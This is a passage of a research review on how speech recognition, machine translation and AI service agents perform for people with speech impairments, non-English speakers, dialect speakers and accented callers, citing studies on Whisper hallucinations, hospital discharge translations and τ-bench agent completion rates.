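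In the October 2023 transcripts, Mei and colleagues found 56 cases of invented text from Whisper, 53 of them from people with aphasia, and none from the other five services. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had earlier produced invented text still did so, nine of them from people with aphasia.

Later Whisper models still invent text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of clips with no speech in them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88 percent on different clips and cut it to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal signals. These rates do not apply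 to a caller who merely pauses, though pauses can also lead Whisper to invent text. So can repeated sounds. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) tested Whisper on podcasts with people who stutter and found that repeated sounds led it to invent text more than 20 percent of the time.

CrisperWhisper, the variant that transcribed the Bradford and Leicester speakers, did better. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), its developers' paper, reports that the model invented no harmful text when transcribing the problem recordings from *Careless Whisper*, though it got stuck repeating words on ten of them. Deleting every word shorter than 50 milliseconds removed the repetitions.

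The fault can also spread beyond Whisper, because developers train other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026). In *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, Alabbad and Alhoshan (2026) reviewed 19 healthcare studies that combined speech recognition with language models. About half used Whisper, and few tested systematically whether the systems worked equally well for different groups.

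### Captions for people who cannot hear the question

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people may rely on automatic captions to follow a clerk's questions. The accuracy of these captions depends on the clerk's accent and microphone, and the person reading them may be unable to check them against the sound.

Captions with the same word error rate (WER) can be more or less useful depending on which words are wrong. Suppose a clerk asks ten questions of 12 words each, and the captions get six of the 120 words wrong, a WER of 5 percent. The reader can still answer every question if the errors fall on words like "the" and "please", but may answer six of the ten wrongly if they fall on a month, an amount or a "not" in six different questions.

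A caption with a higher word error rate (WER) can be more useful to a reader. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to recognise impaired speech, in which two systems transcribed the question "how do you spell exercise". One produced "how do you feel exercise", with a WER of 20 percent. The other produced "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40 percent, but only this version would let a reader answer the question.

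The contest also used a score for meaning, based partly on ratings by human readers, which gave these transcripts 42 and 90 percent. Across 29 systems, however, its averages correlated almost perfectly with WER (−0.96), so an average meaning score would add little to WER when an office chooses caption software. Some meaning scores also fail on names. Toyin and colleagues report that one recogniser turned "to Callier center" into "to calgary center" and another turned it into "to cali or centers". A popular measure rated both as 86 percent similar to the original, although neither identifies the right building. An office would learn more by counting how many questions reach the reader with every essential word intact.

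Accuracy scores also leave out delay. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes several live transcription systems of nearly equal accuracy that were entered in a later round of the contest. The first took a median of 7.35 seconds to show a word that stayed on the screen, and the later ones took about 0.4 seconds. With a seven-second delay, a clerk could be on the next question before the caption of the previous one appeared.

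Captioning a voice agent's questions may not require a recogniser. A cascade has the text of its reply before it speaks, so the service can show that text. *Souffleur* does something similar, revealing the words of each reply on a screen at the pace of the voice. On an ordinary phone call, the service would have to send the text another way, for example as a message.

### Donated recordings and personal models

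The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, and from people who have had a stroke. Developers use these recordings to fine-tune existing speech recognisers, which means training them further on this kind of speech. In the project's 2025 contest, the winning team reached a word error rate of 8.11 percent on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data, compared with 17.82 percent for an unmodified Whisper model. People with Parkinson's supplied about three-quarters of the speech, so the result is weaker evidence for the other conditions.

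Nguyen and colleagues had a broader mix of speakers and about 950 hours of recordings. They measured character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, and grouped 124 new speakers by how badly an off-the-shelf recogniser did on them. On sentences that were not in the training data, the results were:

| How hard the speaker is to recognise | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
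|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderate | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Severe | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severe | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people with the highest error rates gained most, but the recogniser still gets nearly a third of their characters wrong. Their error rate was about half as high, at 16.4 percent, when most of the test sentences had also appeared in training. A supplier could therefore make a product look much better by testing it on familiar sentences. But a wage line needs to recognise only amounts, months and a few other phrases, so donated recordings of those phrases might help it a lot.

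Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, worked with a colleague to build a personal speech recognition model from a few hundred recordings of his own speech. Condado and Lobo (2026) report in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* that it cut Whisper large-v3's word error rate from 30 to 12 percent on 100 new utterances. A mobile app uses the model to repeat his words in a synthetic voice. Someone with such an app could perhaps use it to call a benefits office without the office having to change its own speech recogniser, although the office's software could add errors of its own.

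This is the case of one person with a technical background, and the method takes a few hours of recordings and a couple of days of computing. People who tire quickly when they speak may not manage the recordings, and someone with ALS may have to repeat them as the disease progresses. Most research is also on English speech. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found 152 on English and 22 on German, the next most common. Fewer than a fifth of the papers reviewed reported working with people who stutter or with speech therapists.

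Better recognition will not help everyone. In the 2023 survey, 22 percent of the people who stuttered and were familiar with voice assistants said that speaking took too much physical effort, and some would prefer to type even if the software understood them perfectly.

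## Machine translation across languages

When a Somali speaker phones an English-speaking office, even a perfect transcript is no use to the clerk until a person or a machine translates it, and the reply must then be translated into Somali. Much of the evidence on how well machines do this comes from hospitals, which have mostly tested discharge instructions, the sheets that tell patients what to take at home and when to come back.

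### Why quality differs between languages

Hospitals use two kinds of translation software. Neural machine translation models only translate, and they learn from sentences paired with human translations. Large language models learn from general text in many languages and have uses besides translation. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models make better use of the surrounding passage but can also produce plausible text with no basis in the original.

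Both kinds need training text, which is scarce for low-resource languages. Tagalog and Haitian Creole each account for less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*). Only a small part of that text is medical, so a language's word for "feeding tube" may hardly appear.

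A hospital can supply more text to train a translation model, but it will usually have the least text in the languages that need it most. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes how Seattle Children's Hospital tried to improve a Microsoft translation model with its own translated leaflets, of which 1,917 were in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali. In a small trial, the leaflets improved only the Vietnamese version.

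Translation quality also depends on how much a language differs from English, including in word order and in what a speaker has to state. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". If a caller says that "o" has stopped working, the software has to guess whose job has ended unless an earlier sentence makes this clear. Chinese has plenty of training text, but its grammar is very different from that of English, and Martos and colleagues point out that machine translation tends to do worse between languages with such different grammars.

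Scarce training data may be a bigger problem than a language's distance from English. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of Google Translate that found accuracies of 94 percent for Spanish, 90 for Tagalog, 82.5 for Korean, 81.7 for Chinese, 67.5 for Farsi and 55 for Armenian. Farsi and Armenian did worst even though they are distantly related to English, while Tagalog, Korean and Chinese are unrelated to it.

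A translation can also be correct in one dialect and unfamiliar in another. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), one reviewer marked a language model down for translating "concussion" as "conmoción cerebral". Some Spanish speakers say "concusión" instead, and the researchers judged the translation acceptable. Haitian Creole has medical words from both French and English. The models that Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested used almost no words from French, which may not suit a patient who learned the French terms at school.

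Many bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A caller might say "me pagaron el overtime el viernes" ("they paid me the overtime on Friday"). Software set up only for Spanish may mishandle "overtime", the word that matters most to a benefits office. Sometimes a good translation should mix languages too. The translators who reviewed the output for Wu and colleagues wanted medicine names left in English so that patients could find the medicines at the pharmacy.

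### Fluent text with the wrong meaning

In Seattle, one translation of instructions for parents read "make sure the test tube is in the right place" before feeding a child. The original said nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach. In another, the changes in sensation that patients should expect after surgery became "changes in poetry." A third kept only the sentence "I do not feel good" and omitted the instruction after it to take rescue medicines.

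The nurse who hands over the sheet can read only the English, and the parent can read only the translation. The word "poetry" might make a parent suspicious, but nothing in the translation shows that an instruction is missing. Even a parent who notices an error can't recover the right instruction from the translation alone.

Clumsy writing can at least warn readers that a translation may be wrong. The Seattle software scored lower for fluency than for accuracy in all four languages, and its Somali was so poor that many readers would probably have noticed. Newer output has fewer of these signs. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference paper, professional interpreters often mistook machine translations for human ones.

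Staff sometimes check a translation by using software to translate it back into English. This can expose some errors, but it can miss a word with two meanings. Wu and colleagues report that Google Translate rendered the "dates" of a pregnancy as "appointments" in Albanian. If the software then translated that word back as "dates", the English would match the original.

### The Seattle comparison

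Martos and colleagues split 34 sets of discharge instructions that the hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024 into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated every section into four languages. Other professional translators then scored both versions without being told which was which, and the same person scored both versions of any given section.

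An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care. The table gives the percentage of sections, and of complete instruction sets, with at least one such error.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, human | Complete sets, AI | Complete sets, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
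| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sets contained an error that could affect care, so a hospital that required error-free software would be holding it to a higher standard than its patients' current translations meet. The error rate was still higher with the software than with professional translators, by 32 percentage points for Chinese sections, 27 for Vietnamese and 79 for Somali.

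In Spanish, the software and the human translators each made errors in ten sections. The software's errors were spread over eight sets of instructions and the humans' over four. That difference could easily be chance, but 34 sets are too few to rule out that more families would get faulty instructions from the software.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons within one, because each language had its own raters. The Chinese raters may have been stricter than the Vietnamese ones. Raters may also have recognised some of the AI versions by their awkward style and marked them down, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 79 points.

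The larger limitation is that the software, Azure AI Translator, is a conventional neural translation model. The hospital had also tried a language model, on two sets of instructions per language, and rejected it partly because staff feared that it would invent text. The Somali result is a good reason not to use Azure AI Translator for Somali, but it gives little idea of how a current language model would do.

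### Tests of language models

Carreras Tartak and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real emergency-department instructions into Spanish. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified interpreters gave average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 on every measure, and "conmoción cerebral" was the only translation that any of them rated below the acceptable level. The study had no human translations for comparison, and the reviewers presumably knew that all the translations were machine-generated. However, the instructions were free text from a working hospital, including any typing errors and jargon.

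The 2026 conference paper did compare machine translations with human ones, using 53 instructions written by emergency staff. It tested GPT-4o and Google Translate against professional translations in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. Both tools were "non-inferior" for accuracy and severity of errors in all three languages, meaning that any shortfall in their average scores was very unlikely to exceed a limit set in advance. They fell short only on fluency, in Spanish and Portuguese.

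The conference paper's Chinese result contradicts Seattle's. Its looser limit (0.5 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.2 in Seattle) does not explain the difference, because Seattle's Chinese translations would have failed that limit too. The difference may come from better software or from a weaker human benchmark, since the paper used medical interpreters, who mainly work with speech, while Seattle used translators.

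Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, in the versions that anyone could use in September 2024, on three languages. One professional translator per language scored them:

| Language | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 3.75 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3.94 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Vietnamese | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.69 |

The only statistically significant gap was between ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate for Albanian. The translators flagged no potentially harmful errors from ChatGPT-4, but they did flag some from Copilot and Google Translate, such as abbreviations that Albanian or Brazilian patients would not understand.

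That clean record is weak evidence of safety because the test used only four short instructions, which the researchers adapted from real ones. ChatGPT-4 also dropped the word "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in Albanian instructions for bleeding in pregnancy, so a patient could have mistaken a statement about her baby's heart for one about her own. The translator did not class this error as harmful.

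The Vietnamese scores look mediocre as well, even though the translator found nothing dangerous. Seattle's four Vietnamese scores average 3.5 for the software and 4.1 for the human translators, and all three tools in the later test scored closer to 3.5. Different people did the scoring, so the comparison is rough.

### Low-resource languages and automatic scores

The most encouraging results for low-resource languages come from Anyaegbuna and colleagues. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 patient-education documents into eight languages, then had the models translate the results back into English. A program called LaBSE turned the original and the back-translation into lists of numbers, A and B, and compared them:

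similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950, compared with 0.954 for Spanish. An earlier study found that ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese, so the Haitian Creole score could be a big improvement.

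But no one who knew Haitian Creole or Tagalog rated the translations. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes how a University of Colorado team compared automatic scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish translations. The scores often failed to reflect wrong medication instructions and missing warnings. Yanjun Gao, a researcher on the team, gives the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food", which can still score well because nearly all the words match. Word error rate has the same weakness when a "not" is missing.

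Another automatic score, which compared the models' translations with professional ones, did show a gap, with 0.879 for the high-resource languages and 0.837 for the low-resource ones. Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest that the models merely phrase things differently from human translators in the low-resource languages. Worse translation would produce the same gap, and only bilingual readers could tell which explanation is correct. The documents were polished leaflets about cancer and vaccines, which are easier to translate than a doctor's hurried notes.

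Human experts were less impressed with recent models in Arabic. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 50 radiologists, nearly all native Arabic speakers, rated patient-friendly versions of five breast-scan reports. Gemini averaged 3.73 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.54 and GPT-5 3.03. None of the 15 translations confused left and right, an error that could be disastrous in such a report. The models had to simplify the reports as well as translate them, so the middling scores may partly reflect the simplification. The study also had no human-written versions for comparison.

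### When a chatbot answers in another language

Some services skip translation and have a language model answer directly in the person's language. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a test of this approach with Taraaz, a non-profit that studies how AI affects human rights. Respond Crisis Translation provides human translators to refugees and documents asylum claims that it says failed because of machine translation. It therefore has an interest in the result, but its linguists know the languages and the situations.

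Eight of those linguists carried out 655 evaluations of how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered questions that refugees ask about health care, asylum, schools and surveillance. Answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish were less accurate and less useful than the English ones. The gap in accuracy was widest for Kurdish and Pashto, and some of the Kurdish text was nonsense.

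Other failures were mainly in the advice rather than the grammar. One question came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, who could not see a doctor and asked about herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to list any and stressed how serious the symptoms were, but it never did so in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish. A Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which would be dangerous advice even in a flawless translation.

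The team also had a Gemini-based system grade the same answers. The linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, and the automatic grader flagged 159. In several cases it recorded a safety warning that the answer did not contain. All three chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and two were small, cheap models, so the strongest current ones may do better. But public services often choose small, cheap models.

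### Where written translation is good enough

Machine translations of written health instructions into Spanish are now close to professional quality. Several tests of different software found this, including one in which even the conventional model matched human translators on serious errors. Translations into Brazilian Portuguese are probably close too. The evidence on Chinese is conflicting, and a hospital would have to test its own tool on its own documents before relying on it.

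For Vietnamese, Albanian and Arabic, software can produce a useful draft, but its scores are too low for anyone to hand over the draft without reading it first. There is no good evidence that software does even that well for Somali, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review of recent research, cites a 2025 study of six languages, including Somali, in which translation quality was again weaker for languages with little digital text.

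In the same study, machine drafts corrected by people were at least as good as professional translations and took much less time. The time saved matters because professional translation often takes days, and many patients meanwhile go home with instructions in English. US health rules already require human review of machine translations of critical documents.

Nearly all of this evidence is about translation out of English. A benefits office that takes requests also needs translation into English, often of short, informal messages with missing accents and local slang. Good results on discharge instructions don't guarantee good results on such messages.

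### Live interpretation

Interpreting a conversation is harder for software than translating a document. The software usually has to recognise the speech first, which accents, pauses and noise make difficult, and it has to work quickly enough to keep the conversation going. Briva-Iglesias adds interruptions, unfinished sentences and code-switching to these difficulties, and finds that research on live machine interpreting in health care is limited. Professional interpreters still do better than most digital tools in complex conversations.

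*AI-TransLATE*, a December 2025 paper on a speech tool for intensive care, is one of the few recent tests to score the quality of the interpretation itself. Bilingual members of the research team acted out scripted conversations, and two evaluators scored the tool's work. The tool reached the acceptable level of 16 out of 20 in all four languages. It was consistently good in Spanish and Turkish, but in Chinese and Arabic it sometimes left things out or got medical terms wrong. Turkish grammar is very unlike English grammar, so a language's distance from English cannot alone explain the ranking. The developers evaluated their own tool, and they did so without real intensive care patients, who are often weak, frightened or hard to hear.

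Hospitals have started using machine translation with patients. In a pilot that began in September 2024, Northern Ireland's Southern Trust gave handheld translators to two emergency departments and some GP practices. A person speaks into the device, which repeats the words in the other language. Managers said the devices would supplement human interpreters, not replace them, according to Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024). They were meant for patients who arrive without an interpreter or whose language the trust cannot cover at short notice.

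*Trial a Translator* (2025), a summary from the region's Children and Young People's Strategic Partnership (CYPSP), reports that every respondent found the device easy to use and that 95 percent said it improved contact with patients. A Bulgarian woman liked being able to explain her situation at her own speed, with nobody else in the conversation. Some patients may prefer a machine for that reason, especially if the interpreter would otherwise be a relative or someone from a small local community.

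But these results measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a conversation even if the device made a mistake. A third of respondents had some difficulty with the device. It covers 108 languages, but some only as text on its screen, which doesn't help patients who cannot read. The summary advises users to check on the screen that the device has picked up their words correctly. That can catch a recognition error, but a nurse who knows no Bulgarian still can't check the translation. Pocketalk (2025), which makes a similar device, concedes in its account of a GP trial that staff could not verify accuracy and took patients' body language as a sign that the device was working.

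St James's Hospital in Dublin, Ireland, booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, most often for Ukrainian and Russian. In July 2026 it was looking for a translation tool for urgent situations and quick questions about medical history (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). These are sensible uses because the questions are short and predictable, a patient can point to where it hurts, and staff can ask again if an answer makes no sense. There is less reason to switch for longer consultations. *Study highlights impact of language barriers in ophthalmology care* (Medical Independent, 2025) reports that professional interpreters gave the best results in a study of eye patients with limited English at University Hospital Limerick.

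Newspaper columnist Newton Emerson is more optimistic, arguing in *Lost in translation* (2026) that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. This assumes that emergency departments are the hardest case. In some ways they are, because they are noisy and everyone is in a hurry. But much of the talk there is simple, and a doctor can also examine the patient, while a judge has only the words. Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, is also considering AI (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). A hospital pilot would provide very little evidence about whether a machine can interpret a witness under cross-examination.

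## Chatbots and voice agents that take requests

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that look up or change records. People reach it by typed chat or by phone. When a hospital uses translation software, a nurse or patient still has to act on the result, but an agent carries out requests itself, so its mistakes can enter the database without going through a member of staff.

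### Five steps that can fail

In one task from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a customer wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard and a smart thermostat. If the shop doesn't have the kind of keyboard she wants, she would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent first has to understand both exchanges and the condition. It then has to ask for any missing information, such as how she will pay a price difference, and check who she is. Finally, it has to call the exchange tool with the right order and item numbers and tell her what it has done.

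Word error rate measures only speech transcription, so it doesn't apply to typed chats. The usual measure for agents is the task completion rate, the share of requests in which the agent correctly does everything the person asked. τ-bench counts a task as complete only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the customer wanted. An agent asked to exchange a thermostat and a keyboard gets no credit if it exchanges only the thermostat.

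Even recent voice agents fail most hard calls. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen agents on 100 simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line, running each call three times. Grok Voice completed 44.7 percent of the calls, Gemini 3.8 Live 40.1 percent, GPT-Live 1 39.2 percent and the weakest agent 17.3 percent. The researchers work at Veris AI, whose platform ran the simulations. They deliberately chose difficult combinations of two to four requests, so completion rates would probably be higher on an ordinary billing line.

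In 99.0 percent of scored calls, the agents kept the account closed until the caller had passed the identity check. This figure includes calls in which the caller never passed. The agents made all the required account changes correctly in only 54.8 percent of scored calls.

Callers often could not tell when a call had gone wrong. The simulated caller, itself a voice model, recorded its goal as met in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed in 54 percent of them. Someone who hears "your payment is recorded" cannot tell whether the agent recorded the right amount, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the call would miss the error.

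Background speech did more harm than other noise. Agents completed 38.7 percent of calls with no background noise, 41.4 percent with street noise, 27.4 percent with café chatter and 8.6 percent with a television on. Some replied to the broadcast as if the caller had spoken. People who share a crowded home may therefore get worse service than people who can call from a quiet room, whatever their accent.

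### Real people and a retail chatbot

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had real people type requests to a retail agent built on GPT-4o. They took 18 tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and gave each person two harder and two easier ones. The US participants were White people who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English (SAE) and Black people who described theirs as mostly African American English (AAE). The agent completed these shares of their tasks:

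| Age | SAE speakers | AAE speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 19 points |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11 points |

The overall gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Most groups had about 40 people, but the oldest group of AAE speakers had only 22, who did four tasks each. The gap in that age group is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

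Most of the difference came from the agent taking the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, which happened in 39.0 percent of the AAE speakers' tasks and 25.2 percent of the SAE speakers'. The agent left out a required action in 23.0 and 18.5 percent of tasks, respectively. Rates of unnecessary actions and of wrong or missing information in the replies differed by no more than about a percentage point between the two groups.

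The reason the details were wrong is less clear. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real people and traced 62 percent of the failures to the user, 24 percent to the agent and 11 percent to both. They did not publish this breakdown by dialect. Many of the users' errors were ambiguous messages or failures to follow all of their instructions. Some of these failures come from the test itself, because people making their own requests have no script to follow. But people also send ambiguous messages in real life, and a good agent would ask what they meant.

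The comparison also cannot separate dialect from race, because all the SAE speakers were White and all the AAE speakers were Black. Participants could copy the wording of the instructions, which were in standard English. The two groups' messages were almost equally long and equally polite, but the researchers did not report how much AAE grammar anyone typed. The study is good evidence that a retail agent served one group worse than the other, but weaker evidence that grammar was the reason.

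In three other countries, people aged 18 to 34 had completion rates of 46.2 percent in India, 43.7 percent in Nigeria and 43.5 percent in Kenya. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the study had only about 40 people per country and could have missed a moderate difference.

The agent ran on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues chose it because it is older than τ-bench and so could not have been trained on its tasks. The model is now more than two years old. Newer agents would probably complete more of these tasks for everyone, but the study cannot show whether the gap would shrink.

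### Simulated customers

Most tests of agents use no people at all. A second language model plays the customer, which is cheap and lets developers run thousands of conversations. Seshadri and colleagues checked how well this works by comparing success with simulated and real users at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ (share of attempts at the level × |success with real users − success with simulated users|)

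The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English. An error of zero would mean that simulated users gave the right answer at every level.

The researchers had chosen the 18 tasks so that the agent completed 50 percent of them with simulated users. That rate was almost exactly the average for SAE speakers but about 11 points above the average for AAE speakers. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore have overestimated how well the agent served AAE speakers.

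Simulated users were also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. Among US participants, the agent completed 30.8 percent of the tasks that it had never completed with simulated users. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated runs each, and the agent may have failed all five by chance. But tasks with a 60 percent success rate in simulation had a rate of only 39.0 percent with real people, and chance is a poor explanation for that drop.

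The simulated users wrote "please", "thank you" and similar phrases in 39.2 percent of their messages, about twice as often as real people did. Telling them to be less polite cut the calibration error for AAE speakers by 4.9 points but raised it by 2.4 points for SAE speakers. Giving them local names and cities made the simulation more accurate for India and less accurate for Kenya. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent completed 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did.

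These results are a reason for caution about every simulated test of voice agents, including the one by Meyer and colleagues. Such tests can still show how an agent fails, but a group's simulated completion rate may be far from the rate its real members would get.

### Dialect in text

Typed requests carry no accent, but their vocabulary and grammar can still reflect the user's dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested models on about 1,200 problems in maths, logic, programming and planning, each written in Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE) with the same meaning. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 63.3 percent of the SAE versions and 59.6 percent of the AAE versions. With it, the model solved 91.1 and 88.0 percent. Reasoning made the model much more accurate in both dialects but narrowed the gap only from 3.7 to 3.1 percentage points. All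 eight models in this test did worse on AAE.

The three-point loss raises the error rate from 8.9 to 12.0 percent, an increase of about a third. These figures come from logic puzzles, not service requests, so they do not predict an agent's completion rate. But they isolate the effect of wording much better than the retail study does, because only the dialect of each problem changes.

Yang then tested whether the gap came from the tokenizer, which splits text into words or pieces of words before the model processes it. "Building" may be a single token while "buildin" takes several, and AAE texts needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word. Yang made nine smaller open models process both versions letter by letter. The accuracy gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so uneven splitting cannot be the main cause.

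The differences were already there after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Nine base models all had higher loss on AAE, by an average of 0.56 per token, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times (e^0.56) as high.

Training on a text shifts a model's internal settings in some direction, and Yang also compared these directions on a scale where 1 means identical. Two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in SAE scored 0.57. By this measure, dialect affected training more than content did, but the measure may mostly pick up unusual spelling and word forms, since SAE text with 15 percent of its letters deleted scored 0.36 against the original.

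Later training could in principle close the gap. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers and steer it towards better ones. The ten reward models that Yang tested are unlikely to close the gap because they had no consistent preference, favouring SAE on programming problems and AAE on planning problems. However, Yang trained no models. Yang found differences between dialects at every stage, but the experiments cannot show how much each stage contributes to the loss of accuracy.

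Language models also tend to drift from AAE into standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test of six open models on real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" as the next words. In a larger multiple-choice test, Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 59.9 percent of the time after AAE text, while Gemma-3 picked the AAE one 63.4 percent of the time. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest preference for standard English in every model.

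This test measured which continuation a model prefers, not how often an agent rewords a customer's request. But agents do reword requests, for example when they confirm them or write notes for staff. Turning "Imma" into "I'm going to" is harmless, but dropping a habitual "be" removes the information that something happens regularly, and the clerk who reads the note may never see the original.

The same six models often judged the mood of a post differently after its translation into standard English. For between 13 and 48 percent of posts, depending on the model, the label changed between positive, negative and neutral. These figures leave out posts whose label also changed between two AAE versions. If a service uses such labels to decide which callers sound upset enough for a hand-over, dialect could affect who reaches a person. (Prejudice in the final decision about a person is a separate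 problem.)

Adjusting the models' internal signals during use made the models 18 to 24 points more likely to continue AAE with AAE, but they still responded in standard English between a third and a half of the time.

### Accents on the phone

Voice agents face all these problems and accents as well. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, gave spoken versions of τ-bench tasks to agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026. Synthetic voices played the callers. The researchers started with American accents on a quiet line and added one difficulty at a time. The agents completed these shares of the 114 retail tasks:

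| Call conditions | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American accents, quiet line | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Background noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Varied accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and side remarks added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All three added | 30% | 45% | 39% |

xAI's agent scored 18 points lower with non-American accents than with American ones, OpenAI's scored 11 points lower, and Google's only one point lower. A company that chose between xAI and Google using only American voices would have picked xAI and given many callers with other accents worse service. OpenAI's agent was still the best of the three for callers with other accents, despite its drop.

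These figures are rough. xAI's agent did better with accents, noise and interruptions combined than with accents alone, although noise and interruptions should not help. With 114 tasks, differences of several points can easily be chance. The callers also shared only seven synthetic voices, and a synthetic accent may differ from a real one.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested a simpler skill in newer models, with many more trials. They used a speech synthesiser to produce the same 120 sentences in 24 voices that varied in gender, age and accent, and asked the models a comprehension question about each sentence. Because they had no access to the models' inner workings, they compared only the answers. The models answered correctly this often:

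| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The error rate for gpt-realtime-2 was 6.2 percent with General American voices and 11.9 percent with Mandarin-accented ones. Accuracy also varied with the speaker's apparent age, by 3.2 percentage points on this model and 2.5 on Gemini. All the voices came from one Google synthesiser, which may produce some accents less clearly than others. The ranking was the same on the OpenAI and Google models, so the result probably does not depend on Google's model processing Google's voices, but a badly synthesised accent would reduce accuracy on both.

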